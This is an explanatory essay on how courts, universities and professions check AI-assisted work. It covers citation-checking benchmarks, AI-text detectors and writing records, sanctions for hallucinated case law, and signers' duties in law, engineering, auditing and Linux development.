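To measure how well AI systems find citation errors, Liu and colleagues took 1,000 excerpts from 245 federal appellate briefs and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 statements by language models about what a case decided. They tested the systems on 390 of these 1,300 items and let them search CourtListener and the web in up to 30 steps. Recall is the share of errors that a system flagged, and precision is the share of its flags that were right.

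| Type of error | Recall, GPT-5 | Recall, Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | 100% | 93.5% |
| Name and number belong to different cases | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Case does not support the point | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| **All errors** | **84.4%** | **62.8%** |
| **Precision of flags** | **40.8%** | **76.1%** |

The two systems used different search software, so the table doesn't isolate the models' abilities. Both are older than the best models available now. Wrong pages were hard to find partly because free copies of opinions often lack official page numbers.

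A simple lookup will not flag a real case cited for something the court never said, because the name and number match. GPT-5's recall of 83.2% for this error suggests that AI can now do much of the reading needed to catch it, but the test probably overstates its ability. About 260 of the 416 misdescribed holdings in the full dataset come from the 300 statements written by language models. Only 42 of those statements were correct, so a system that marked nearly everything wrong would score well on them. In Demir's tests, models often accepted a wrong holding. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) describes another type of error, in which a claim about a real decision includes a plausible detail that the decision does not contain, such as the length of a prison sentence. Checkers of this kind can show a reader where to look, but a brief that passes one may still misdescribe the law.

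### False alarms and people without lawyers

Nearly 60% of the passages that GPT-5 flagged were fine. That share would probably be higher in ordinary briefs, because about a quarter of the benchmark's citations contained errors and ordinary briefs usually have far fewer.

A simple lookup has the same problem. Of 27,949 citations that Liu and colleagues extracted from briefs written before ChatGPT, CourtListener could not find 2,854, or about 10%. Most of these used Westlaw's or Lexis's own numbering. At that rate, a brief with 20 genuine cases would get two false flags on average, and about 88% of such briefs would get at least one, if each citation is equally likely to be missing. If an AI tool invents 0.2% of the cases it cites, the lookup would flag about 50 genuine cases for every invented one. A court that automatically rejected flagged briefs would mostly reject briefs with no invented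 cases.

Better systems search other sources before flagging a case that is missing from CourtListener. Among 132 genuine citations missing from that database, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66%, GPT-5 25% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 11%. At the 11% rate, roughly 20% of briefs citing 20 genuine cases would get a false flag because of a missing citation. When a court saves money on the checker, people have to answer more false flags.

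A lawyer with a subscription can show in a minute that a wrongly flagged case is real. For someone without a lawyer, the case may be behind a paywall, and Liu and colleagues note that commercial providers often charge up to $100 per search. A person who found the case on a free website can send the link, but one whose only source is a chatbot should leave the case out, even though it may be real and helpful.

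The proposed Hyperlink Rule exempts people without lawyers unless the court orders otherwise. This spares them the cost but leaves out the group responsible for most of the American cases in Charlotin's database. Florida instead holds them to the same promise as lawyers. Such a promise is easier to keep in Canada, where the free database CanLII covers all the country's courts and is generally complete for decisions since 2001. An Ontario tribunal could reasonably tell a party that verifying a case took only "a simple search on CanLII".

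Liu and colleagues recommend free access to all American opinions, and court guides that explain how to verify a citation. They cite New Jersey's December 2024 guide as one that doesn't mention AI. Free access would help everyone who checks a brief, and would also help courts check briefs with their own software. Liu and colleagues warn that without free access, heavier sanctions may lead people without lawyers to give up AI altogether.

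### Replacing reading or making time for it

Automatic checks could save judges and clerks a lot of time. A text search would have exposed the invented quotations in *Noland* in seconds. Liu and colleagues hope clerks would use the saved time to help people without lawyers. Clerks could also use it to read more of the cited cases.

But a clean report might persuade people that a brief needs no further checking. Students in Skitka's flight simulations often missed events that the computer aid had failed to announce, and a judge could likewise overlook a misdescribed case because the software had marked it as found. Careful wording in the report could help. "Case located, support not checked" is less reassuring than a green tick and would be accurate for a simple lookup.

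The effect on authors depends on what readers do with the time they save. In the earlier example, automating the lookup saves the author $50 but doesn't make reading the cases any more worthwhile. If opponents and clerks spend the saved time reading, and detect three in ten misdescribed cases instead of one, the loss needed to make reading worthwhile for the author falls from $70,000 to about $23,300.

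## Tool bans and records of how work was done

A teacher can't check for learning the way a judge can check a citation against a law report. Suppose an economics student hands in an essay on why a minimum wage can raise employment in a town with one large employer. Every source is real and the argument is sound. The student may have worked it out alone, asked a chatbot to explain it until it made sense, or pasted in the chatbot's answer without reading it. The essay could be the same in each case, so holding the student accountable for the essay alone doesn't show whether they learned anything. Schools and universities therefore try to control how students work.

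*Talk is cheap* (Corbin, Dawson and Liu, 2025) treats this as a problem of validity. A grade should measure what a student can do, but generative AI lets students complete a task without having the ability the grade certifies.

### What a teacher can see

The simplest control is for a teacher to tell students how they may use AI. The teacher can ban it outright or use a traffic-light system, in which red typically means no AI, amber means limited use and green means free use. AI-use scales add more levels, such as one that allows AI for planning but not for drafting. Other controls use software to examine the finished text or to record the student at work.

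| Control | What it records | What a teacher can infer | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or AI-use scale | Nothing | Which rule the student received | The essay rarely shows which steps involved AI |
| AI-text detector | A score for the finished text | The wording resembles AI writing | It flags some honest work and misses some AI text |
| Version history | Successive drafts | When each part of the text appeared | Text written elsewhere arrives in one block |
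| Keystroke record | Typing, deletions, pauses and pastes | How the words entered the document | It doesn't show who thought of them |

Scales are hard to follow, even for students who want to. If a scale allows AI for planning, the economics student may ask a chatbot for an outline and get one so detailed that only the linking sentences are left to write. Northeastern University's *Assessment in an AI-Ubiquitous World* summarizes research by Corbin and others that found widespread confusion about acceptable use, with students constructing their own ethical frameworks.

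### Detectors and false accusations

An AI-text detector is usually a model trained on examples of human and AI writing to tell them apart. The teacher gets a score, often with the suspicious passages highlighted. Depending on the product, a score of 70% may estimate how much of the text came from AI or how likely it is that any did, but it doesn't measure how much the student understands.

A detector can miss AI text, and it can also flag work that a student wrote. When a ban works well and few students cheat, a larger share of the detector's accusations are false, so a teacher can trust it less. Suppose 1,000 students submit essays under a ban, and a detector flags 80% of AI essays and 1% of honest ones (illustrative rates). If 200 students break the ban, the detector flags 160 of them and eight honest students, so about one accusation in 21 is false. If only 20 break it, the detector flags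 16 of them and about ten honest students, so nearly four accusations in ten are false.

An honest student's risk of being falsely flagged also grows over a degree. If each essay has a 1% chance of a false flag and the errors are independent, a student who writes 40 essays has about a 33% chance of at least one false flag. The errors probably aren't independent, though. If a detector, like He and Bu's word-count method, can mistake formulaic or second-language prose for AI text, its false flags will fall repeatedly on the same students.

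A student falsely accused of using AI has little evidence to offer in their defense. An author whose reference is wrongly flagged as fabricated can produce the cited paper, but nobody can look up whether a person wrote a sentence. A teacher can reduce this problem by using a detector only to decide which work needs a closer look, as arXiv does. A high score is then a reason to talk to the student about the essay, not to penalize them.

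Some universities have stopped trying to detect AI use. Curtin University, in Australia, disabled the AI detector in Turnitin, a widely used plagiarism checker, on January 1, 2026. Its guide for teachers assumes that they can't reliably detect or prohibit AI use in unsupervised work, and lets them ban or restrict AI only in supervised work.

### Records of the writing

Writing records are partly a response to the weakness of AI detectors, since students who save their drafts can show them as evidence of how they worked. Word processors such as Google Docs keep a version history automatically. Turnitin Clarity lets students write in Turnitin's software, where the teacher can review how the draft developed. Grammarly Authorship tracks a document as the student writes and classifies the text by apparent origin, such as typed, pasted or AI-generated.

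If 900 words of the economics essay were pasted in at once, the teacher knows that they came from somewhere else, perhaps a chatbot or the student's own notes. If the words were added over four evenings, with false starts and rearranged paragraphs, the record is reasonable evidence that somebody composed the essay in that document. It is weaker evidence that the person understood the economics, because a student can spend four evenings rewording a chatbot's argument.

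A record can also be false because it shows how words were entered into a document, not the thinking behind them. Someone can therefore produce a human-looking record for text that a machine composed. Software can now generate the activity too. According to Northeastern's brief, AI browsers such as Comet can complete an assignment in the learning platform Canvas without any student involvement. Canvas logins and submission times no longer prove that a student took part. This example doesn't test Turnitin Clarity or Grammarly Authorship, or establish how many students fake their records. But a penalty for faking a writing record, like one for faking a log of citation checks, works only if somebody can detect fakes.

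Honest students can have records that look suspicious too. A student who drafts on paper, dictates or writes in another program will leave a record showing large blocks of text with little sign of revision. Students who dictate because of a disability would have to explain themselves more often than their classmates.

Even an accurate record can invade a student's privacy. A full keystroke history includes sentences the student decided to delete, and it shows when they worked and every long pause. On a personal essay, the deletions could reveal more than the final text. A university can limit the intrusion by letting students hold their own records and share them only to answer an accusation. But a student who has no record, or won't share it, may then look guilty.

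Records may be more useful for teaching than for policing. Boston University's *AI Will Break Assessment Before It Fixes It* (2026) summarizes an article in which Chrysanthos Dellarocas describes a shift toward tracking how students think, revise and apply feedback. A student has less reason to fake a draft that earns only comments than one that earns a grade. But somebody has to read the drafts, and Dellarocas warns that the shift could widen the gap between universities with more resources and those with fewer.

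### Rules that only tell students what to do

Corbin and colleagues divide universities' responses to AI into discursive and structural changes. A discursive change relies solely on communicating rules to students, according to the definition that Duke Kunshan University quotes, so its success depends entirely on their "awareness, understanding, and voluntary compliance". Structural changes alter how the assessment task works, according to York University's summary (2026). Telling the economics student to write without AI is discursive, while making the student explain the argument to an examiner is structural, because a student who ignored every rule would still have to answer the questions.

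The case against discursive rules is that teachers can't see how students do unsupervised work, and the finished text rarely reveals it. A rule can't stop a student who decides to break it. An A under a "no AI" rule is therefore little better evidence of ability than an A without one, and the students most likely to lose marks are those who obeyed. Western Carolina University's *Rethinking Assignment Design in the Age of GenAI* (2026) applies this argument to traffic-light systems, AI-use scales and mandatory declarations, though it also calls them helpful first steps. An economist's blog post, *Universities' (and teachers') cheap talk on generative AI and assessment* (2025), more bluntly criticizes lecturers who keep their old assessments and only add a warning.

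Carrigan (2026), who writes about universities and technology, replies that the rules do more than Corbin and colleagues say. He argues that they make it possible for staff and students to talk about AI, and that norms can grow out of those conversations. Once expectations are clear, a university can also run more targeted malpractice investigations. He accepts that the rules don't solve the problem but thinks they are better than no rules.

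Carrigan is right that "voluntary compliance" is too strong for some breaches. A student who hands in fabricated references or leaves a chatbot's remark in the text can be caught, and a clear rule makes the case easier to decide. A clear rule also helps students who want to do the right thing but don't know what it is. But these benefits don't make grades a reliable measure of what students know, because careful cheats leave no such evidence.

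Corbin and colleagues also object, in a passage Carrigan quotes, that universities could use the time they spend on discursive rules to consider structural changes. Taken literally, this seems weak, because a department can write a traffic-light policy in an afternoon, while redesigning a degree takes years. The objection is more serious if the policy lets the department believe it has dealt with the problem. York's slides include a similar warning that institutions may have incentives for "the appearance of change rather than its substance".

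### Sydney's two lanes

The University of Sydney, where Liu works, has rebuilt its assessment system around this distinction. In *Sydney Uni students will use ChatGPT, so let's teach them how*, Bridgeman and Liu (2025) describe the system's two lanes. Lane 1 assessments are secure and take place live and in person. They include interactive oral assessments, demonstrations, observations of practical skills and sometimes exams. Lane 2 assessments are open, so students may use any relevant tool, including generative AI.

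The University of Sydney's two-lane system divides assessments into secure and open ones, rather than into those with AI and those without. In the university's *Frequently asked questions about the two-lane approach to assessment*, the examiner of a secure assessment decides whether to allow AI. According to the university's slides, teachers may allow, restrict or ban AI in a secure assessment but may not restrict or ban it in an open one. Bridgeman and Liu describe this as having "essentially banned the banning of AI".

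Removing unenforceable bans means that honest students no longer compete against classmates who secretly use AI, and teachers have no reason to run a detector on open work. But some students do obey bans, and a few of them would have learned more by struggling through the economics essay alone than by starting from a chatbot's outline. Sydney can't order those students to go without AI at home, so it now has to persuade them that the struggle is worth it.

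In the two-lane system, secure assessments verify learning, mainly at the level of the whole degree, while open ones help students learn within individual units. This makes the system more practical, because the university needs only enough secure assessments to cover what the degree is meant to teach. For a degree with 24 units, that may be far fewer than one for every essay.

It is too early to know whether the system produces more capable graduates. The University of Sydney prepared the new categories for the second semester of 2025 and planned to repeat the process for units starting in 2026. Someone who began a three-year degree in mid-2025 won't finish before 2028. Curtin's use of the same "Lane 1" label shows that the idea has spread, but not that it improves learning. A useful test would compare students' marks in open and secure assessments of the same material, before and after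 the change. If the gap narrowed, students would probably be learning more from the open work. The secure assessments would have to stay equally difficult, because easier exams could also narrow the gap.

### Questioning the student

An oral exam tests a student's understanding directly instead of judging it from the document. If the essay is about the minimum wage, the examiner might point to the paragraph on a town's dominant employer and ask why that firm would hire more people when it has to pay them more. If the student can explain it, the examiner can ask what would happen if three other employers opened in the town or the minimum wage doubled. The student has to answer without help and without knowing the next question in advance. A student who has only memorized an explanation may answer the first question but is much less likely to answer the follow-ups.

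Who wrote the essay matters less in an oral exam. A student who used a chatbot heavily and then mastered the argument will do well, which is the right result if the aim is learning. The examiner also doesn't need an AI detector or a keystroke record. However, a good answer doesn't prove that the student wrote the essay, so an oral exam is poor evidence in a misconduct case if the essay was supposed to be written unaided.

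A supervised written exam works similarly. The examiner can't ask follow-up questions but can test hundreds of students at once with the same paper. Both methods depend on supervision, because a student with a hidden device could still use AI.

Giving 300 students a 15-minute oral exam each takes 75 hours, plus time to prepare questions and record marks. Examining a random fifth of them would take 15 hours and might deter many students from handing in work they don't understand. But it would give the university no direct evidence about the other 240, even though the university vouches for every student to whom it grants a qualification.

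Some students who know the material also perform badly under observation. *The off-ramp*, an essay on equity and inclusion, argues that two-lane assessment will roll back inclusive education because only the secure tasks will count as proof of learning. Open tasks may let students work more flexibly, but they no longer carry the same weight. The University of Sydney's *The Sydney Assessment Framework* does consider how adjustments apply to each type of assessment, and its secure lane includes more than timed exams, so a student who freezes in an exam hall might do well in a practical demonstration. The criticism still applies where a department fills the secure lane with exams because they are cheapest.

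Supervision alone doesn't make anybody verify AI output. An exam without AI may show that a student understands minimum wages, but not that the student would notice when a chatbot gets them wrong. Sydney lets examiners allow AI in secure assessments, so they could test that skill directly. They could give the student a library database and an AI-written essay with a fabricated reference and a false step in the argument, then grade what the student finds. Such a test would measure checking better than a declaration, a writing log or a clean essay.

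### Banning AI from legal drafting

Courts have less reason than universities to care who did the thinking behind a brief. They mainly need it to state the law correctly, and a ban on AI is an indirect way to achieve that.

Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman, of the federal court in northern Illinois, imposed one of the strictest bans. Her standing order, which the law firm Ropes & Gray listed in April 2024, prohibited any use of AI to draft memoranda and barred parties from citing AI as an authority. The order covered all AI, not only chatbots.

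The ban was hard to enforce. In *Shanmugavelandy v. AbbVie*, Coleman learned of a breach because a man representing himself admitted during oral argument in 2025 that he had drafted his pleadings with AI. She appreciated his honesty but took the AI use into account when she dismissed his case. In a later motion, he cited case law that contradicted his own claims, and she presumed from this that he was still using AI, although people also make such mistakes without it.

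Bans inside law firms can fail too. Ropes & Gray also describes *In re Martin*, a bankruptcy case from July 2025, in which a lawyer filed AI-generated citations without reviewing them because he saw nothing "wrong" with them. His firm testified that its policy banned AI for legal research and for generating citations without manual verification. The judge fined counsel $5,500 and ordered attendance at a course on the dangers of AI. These cases show that people break bans but not how often, because a court has no reason to notice a lawyer who obeys a ban or one who breaks it but files accurate citations.

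Federal judges in western North Carolina required lawyers to certify with every brief that no one had used AI to prepare it, according to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*. A lawyer who secretly uses AI therefore has to lie as well as break the rule against using it. That may deter some people, but a clerk can't tell from the certificate whether it is true.

Ryan Walter points out in the National Law Review that under Coleman's ban, a lawyer could research the law with AI, write the memorandum unaided and still cite cases the AI invented. "Drafting" is also vague when a single product finds cases, analyzes them and writes the argument. A ban on using AI only for research would miss errors introduced in the writing, since a model asked only to polish a paragraph can add or alter a quotation.

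The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Judge Coleman's Case Procedures* no longer contains the ban, although Walter wrote in June 2026 as if it were still in force. The page now requires anyone using AI to comply with Rule 11 and its counterpart for discovery, and prohibits AI-generated research that contains false propositions or cites nonexistent cases. The *Standing Order RE Artificial Intelligence* (2025) of the 19th Judicial Circuit Court of Illinois, a state court north of Chicago, similarly lists fabricated citations, holdings and arguments under "prohibited uses" of AI, but it also requires a declaration.

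Both rules work by holding people accountable for output, though they look like tool restrictions. Nobody can know that a chatbot's research is free of false propositions without checking it, so the only safe way to use the tool is to verify what it produces. The new wording also closes Walter's gap, because it applies wherever in the process the false case came from. A judge can enforce it by looking up the citation, without needing a confession.

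### Approved tools that still make mistakes

A firm can limit its lawyers to a list of approved AI tools instead of banning AI. The obvious candidates are products from Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main legal research companies. These products use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a database for relevant documents and a language model writes an answer from them. This should reduce invented cases, since the model is working from real ones. The answer can still be wrong if the search returns the wrong case or the model misreads a relevant one.

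The best-known test of such tools, *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025), found that products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. The errors went well beyond invented cases. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* quotes an example in which Lexis+ AI described a rule as good law and cited the case that had overruled it. LLRX also notes that the paper dates from May 2024, before LexisNexis released Protégé in January 2025 and Thomson Reuters released CoCounsel Legal that August. The test is therefore now mainly of historical interest, and its results are weak evidence of how often the newer products make mistakes.

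*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) describes newer, finer-grained benchmarks that split an answer into separate claims and test whether the retrieved documents support each one. These benchmarks can find a single false sentence in a mostly correct answer. They can't by themselves establish that the answer is good law, because a claim may match the retrieved case even though a later case has overruled it.

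Sanctioned filings show that approved tools remain a problem, but not how large it is. Vaquill counts 117 entries for American lawyers in Charlotin's database that name a tool, and roughly 30 to 40 of them, or between a quarter and a third, name a product for lawyers. Nobody knows how many accurate briefs lawyers wrote with the same products. Some lawyers may also name a respected tool because it sounds more careful than admitting they used a free chatbot.

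*Hill v. Workday*, a 2025 case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, shows how hard it can be to trace an error to its source. A lawyer testified that she had used CoCounsel, an AI tool new to her firm, to help with a brief that cited a nonexistent decision. She first suggested that Westlaw's citation-copying tool had glitched, and later that something had gone wrong when she pasted the text. Judge Peter Kang found a copying error improbable because the docket number, date, court and database number were all wrong. He thought the citation looked like an AI hallucination, but he didn't decide whether CoCounsel had produced it.

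Kang's standing order required people who use AI to keep records that could prove their compliance, such as their prompts. A saved exchange with CoCounsel might have shown where the citation came from. Kang concluded that he didn't need to know, because the lawyer had filed the citation without checking it. He publicly admonished her and required her to circulate his order at her firm and take four hours of courses. The record would have mattered more to the firm, which had to decide whether to keep using the tool.

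Courts don't always treat reliance on a reputable product as carelessness. In *Gharavi v. Google*, decided in the same district in January 2026, a declaration cited a nonexistent Wisconsin criminal case. Charlotin records that the court attributed the error to reliance on Bloomberg Law, found neither recklessness nor bad faith, and denied sanctions. That leniency may be fair to someone who reasonably trusted a legal database, but if lawyers come to expect it for AI answers from approved tools, the list of approved tools will give them a reason to check less.

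The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) is the most revealing case about process. The judges first suspected AI because a brief's electronic file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found that the brief misrepresented the holdings of two cases and included three quotations that did not appear in the real authorities it cited for them. The lawyer, who had 40 years of experience, admitted that CoCounsel had written the first draft and said he had then worked in the same file for six hours.

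A keystroke record of those six hours would have shown the lawyer adding and revising text at length. That would have looked like diligence, yet the false quotations were still there at the end. The court refused to pay him for the appeal, replaced him and referred the matter for possible discipline. It stressed that lawyers must understand a tool's risks even when a trusted legal technology company supplies it.

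The problem still existed in October 2026. Demir cites a federal case from that month in which the person who wrote the filings admitted relying on Westlaw's AI for statements of law and never checking them. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) quotes a public defender who had noticed the same weakness in everyday use by reading the cited cases. The defender explained that if asked whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity, the Westlaw and Lexis tools might give a reasonable-sounding answer and cite a case that doesn't support it.

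An approved list could require that step by approving tasks instead of products. A firm might let its lawyers use CoCounsel to find cases, but require them to open the opinion in the database before quoting or describing it. For each quotation, the lawyer could save a link to the passage so that a colleague could confirm the words in seconds. These links would be harder to fake than a typing history, which software can generate, because an invented quotation wouldn't appear in the court's opinion.

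## Professional duties for work delegated to AI or to others

Lawyers signed other people's work long before AI could draft it. Juniors research briefs, paralegals check citations, and a lawyer in one state files papers that a colleague in another wrote. Engineers and auditors also sign work they did only partly themselves. Each profession has rules about the signer's duties, and lawyers and programmers now apply theirs to AI.

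### How much a lawyer has to check

Under the American Bar Association's (ABA) Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI, published in July 2024, a lawyer who relies on AI output without appropriate independent verification may breach the duty of competence. How much verification is appropriate depends on the tool and the task. The opinion is advisory, and the ABA's Model Rules bind lawyers only in the form that each state has adopted.

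A lawyer who uses AI to summarize 1,000 contracts, for example, can check a small sample of the summaries against the contracts and, if they are accurate, rely on the rest. The opinion sets no sample size. If she checks 50 summaries and finds no errors, she can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 6%, so nearly 60 of the 1,000 summaries could be wrong. That may be good enough for a first look at a company's leases, but not when one missed clause could stop a merger.

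The opinion also allows lawyers to check less when a tool was built for legal work, particularly if their experience with it gives them good reason to trust it. This fits the incentive calculation, in which a check is worth less when errors are rarer. But experience is evidence of accuracy only if the lawyer checked the tool's work. A lawyer who has never opened a cited case can believe a tool is always right even if it misdescribes one case in ten.

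Before submitting AI output to a court, a lawyer must review its analysis and citations and correct any errors. The Sixth Circuit has set a stricter standard. According to Exterro's *E-discovery Case Law Alerts*, it held that no filing should contain citations that a lawyer has not personally "read and verified", and fined two lawyers $15,000 each. The Washington State bar's advisory opinion 202505, which NWSidebar describes as comprehensive, also addresses competent use of AI and candor to courts.

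The ABA's rules on supervision require managers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that everyone in the firm follows professional rules. Under Opinion 512, this includes having a clear policy on AI. A supervising lawyer is responsible for an assistant's misconduct if the lawyer ordered it, approved it, or knew about it in time to limit the damage and did nothing. A supervisor who took reasonable care can therefore avoid discipline for a junior's mistake, but whoever signs a brief has a separate duty to inquire into what it says.

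Opinion 512 also affects who pays for checking. A lawyer who bills by the hour may charge for the time spent reviewing an AI draft, but not for the hours the AI saved. The lawyer therefore earns $400 by checking a 20-case brief. Under a fixed fee, the same check reduces the lawyer's profit, so the lawyer is more tempted to skip it.

### Signing what somebody else wrote

In *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSpot.com Inc* (Kearney, 2026), a trademark case in Philadelphia, three people handled a motion before it reached the court. A newly hired law clerk in New York researched it with Lexis+ AI and LexisNexis Protégé. The clerk's supervisor, Yen-Yi Anderson, asked the clerk to "double confirm" the citations and signed the motion. Jeffrey Goldin, the local lawyer who had vouched for Anderson so that she could appear in Pennsylvania, signed and filed it without reading the cases it cited. The judge's staff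 found eight faulty citations in it.

Anderson argued that she had reasonably relied on the clerk's assurances. Judge Kearney replied that the signer's duty applies "regardless of workflow, staffing model, or internal delegation". He also rejected her complaint that she had only three business days to write the motion, because her client had known about the dispute for much longer.

Anderson's response to the first warning also counted against her. On the day the opponent pointed out a false quotation, her firm learned that the clerk had secretly used AI in two other cases. A week later, she filed a reply brief without rechecking the original motion. After the court demanded an explanation, the firm ran the clerk's account of the citations through AI detectors, but Kearney found no sign that Anderson had ever examined the cases herself. Anderson had to pay $4,000 of her own money to a legal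 aid project. Goldin, who had accepted responsibility and taken a course, paid nothing but had to ask a local lawyers' association to circulate the ruling.

In a similar ruling in November 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had violated professional rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third, local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

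The Delaware order did not excuse the local lawyer for failing to check a brief that arrived late, but the lateness may have reduced the penalty. The lawyer also took responsibility, so it is hard to know which mattered more. Candor alone can count for a lot in that court. Choe-Groves (2026) declined in August to sanction a lawyer there for unreviewed AI arguments, partly because the lawyer appreciated how serious the mistake was. If lateness does reduce the penalty, local counsel who ask for a brief early lose an argument for leniency.

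Other judges have been harsher to people who only signed. Kearney describes a Wyoming case in which the lawyer who drafted the motions paid $3,000 and two colleagues who had not drafted them paid $1,000 each. In a California case, the drafter paid $3,000 and her co-counsel paid $10,000. The co-counsel had skipped their usual check of another firm's work because they had long known her. In Mississippi, Judge Sharion Aycock disqualified every lawyer on both sides, including local counsel, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *A Pox on Everyone's House* (2026).

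In another failure of delegation, Richard Rollo, a partner at Richards, Layton & Finger, used an AI tool to revise a brief for Delaware's Court of Chancery, a state court for corporate disputes, and left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that he chaired the firm's AI subcommittee. When the opponents found invented quotations, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases.

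In her July order in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, Will (2026) wrote that a lawyer can't fulfill the duty through a paralegal, "much less" through an AI program. She ordered Rollo to explain who entered the prompts, what instructions the paralegal received, and whether the paralegal's corrections reached the final brief. A dated record of the citation check would have provided much of this information. She fined Rollo $2,500 in November.

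### Directing the work, documenting it or labeling it

Engineering rules require more than a final check. A licensed engineer may seal plans only if they were in "responsible charge" of the work, which the Alabama Administrative Code defines as direct control, personal supervision and legal responsibility. The engineer must also have made the decisions on technical policy and design. An Alabama engineer who receives a finished bridge design and finds no mistakes still can't seal it, because somebody else made those decisions. A lawyer, by contrast, can properly sign a brief that a stranger wrote if the lawyer verifies everything in it.

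If an engineer uses AI to size the beams in a floor, responsible charge means choosing the loads, layout and safety margins, and understanding why the result follows from them. North Carolina used to let engineers exercise responsible charge only over employees. Its rule has not mentioned employees since May 2024, but the state licensing board's *Responsible Charge Rule Amendment Article* (NCBELS, 2024) explains that the engineer still needs "full professional knowledge of and control" over the work. That wording could cover software as well as outside contractors, provided the engineer actually directs the work.

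The weakness of a seal is that it doesn't show whether the engineer directed the work or merely stamped the plan. Building officials may review the plans, but they don't watch the design process, and a licensing board usually investigates after a complaint. The penalties can be serious. NCDOT's *Ethics Program 2026* (2026), a set of training slides, lists restrictions on an engineer's area of practice, further education and re-examination among the possible results of discipline.

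Auditors must document how they worked. For audits of companies listed in the United States, Auditing Standard 1215 of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) requires a file that lets an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit understand what procedures the team performed, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. The file must also show who did each piece of work, who reviewed it, and when. An oral explanation alone cannot make up for missing documentation.

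A record of the specific checks someone made is more useful than a log of keystrokes because another person can repeat the work. If an auditor records that they compared invoice 4,071 with a bank payment, an inspector can pull the same two documents. A colleague could pick three of the 20 cases in a lawyer's log and look them up.

PCAOB inspectors read a selection of audit files even when nobody has complained, and the incentive calculation suggests that a log needs the same kind of check. Inspectors also look for falsified documents. In 2016 the PCAOB fined Deloitte's Brazilian firm $8 million for issuing false audit reports, altering documents to hide the problem and misleading investigators. Most courts and employers couldn't afford inspections on that scale, but they could repeat three lookups.

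The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has a lighter process. Contributors send proposed changes to maintainers, who decide whether to accept them. Each contributor adds a "Signed-off-by" line certifying that they have the right to submit the code under the project's license. According to the kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, only humans may add that line, and a person who submits AI-generated code must review all of it and take full responsibility for it.

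The certificate concerns the code's origin, so a patch can satisfy it and still crash a computer. The duty to review the code comes from the separate AI rule. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* reports that this rule grew out of a promise to write something down, with no commitment to enforce it. In practice, enforcement depends on maintainers, who can reject a bad patch and examine the same contributor's next one more closely.

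Patches that had AI help should also carry an "Assisted-by" label. In the version released with Linux 7.0, the label includes the tool and the model version, which could help maintainers learn which tools produce poor code. A July 2026 proposal on the Linux Kernel Mailing List would have deleted the label while leaving the submitter's duties unchanged. A copy of the rule from September still has a label, but with only "LLM" in place of the model name. As with declarations in court, maintainers will learn little from that word once most patches carry it.

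| Work | What the signer owes | Who inspects it | What a breach can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court filing | Verification of every authority | Opponents, court staff and judges | Fines, disqualification, referral to the bar |
| Engineering plan | Direct control and the main technical decisions | Building officials; the licensing board, usually after a complaint | Limits on practice, re-examination |
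| Company audit | A file from which others can reconstruct the work | A second partner; PCAOB inspectors | Fines, bans from auditing |
| Linux patch | Review of all AI code, and a label | Maintainers, before they accept it | Rejection, closer scrutiny |

### Whether a signature brings checking

In the most direct test, Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary-care doctors in the Baltimore-Washington area to review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages in a simulation. The doctors could edit each draft before sending it. Four drafts each contained a serious error: a misspelled drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a child's diabetic emergency mistaken for a stomach bug.

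Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. At least 65% missed each error, and only one doctor caught all four. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the doctors missed two-thirds of the errors on average. Skitka's students followed about the same share of wrong instructions in the cockpit, although the doctors were professionals and did not have to operate a joystick at the same time.

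These figures also show that editing a draft is poor evidence of checking it. If at least 65% of the doctors missed an error and at most 45% sent the draft untouched, then at least 20% edited the draft but left an error in. A hospital that counted every edited draft as reviewed would have counted those messages too.

Still, the simulation included only 20 doctors, who had no real patients to harm and no licenses at risk. It had no group that wrote replies without AI, so it can't show whether the drafts made care worse. It also didn't vary who was responsible for the message. Researchers could test the effect of responsibility by having half of the doctors send replies under their own names and the other half prepare them for a colleague to approve. The doctors' confidence suggests the effect would be limited, since 90% trusted the drafts and 75% considered them safe.

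Clinicians seem to rely on drafts less in real use. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a study in a Dutch-speaking hospital setting, covered 919 messages from 100 clinicians. They started from the AI's draft in 58% of cases, and 43% of those replies kept more than a tenth of its text, so only about a quarter of all replies kept that much. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* likewise found that clinicians in real pilots seldom used the drafts and nearly always edited them. But these studies measured how much text clinicians kept, and a reply that keeps little of the draft can still contain an error from it, such as a wrong drug name.

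In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota tested code review by secretly sending Linux maintainers a handful of patches, most of them deliberately flawed. The kernel's Technical Advisory Board later found that the maintainers had caught or ignored all the flawed ones. This is encouraging, but the maintainers were checking strangers' work before accepting it, which is different from checking a draft one has asked for. The sample is also far too small to estimate how often maintainers miss errors.

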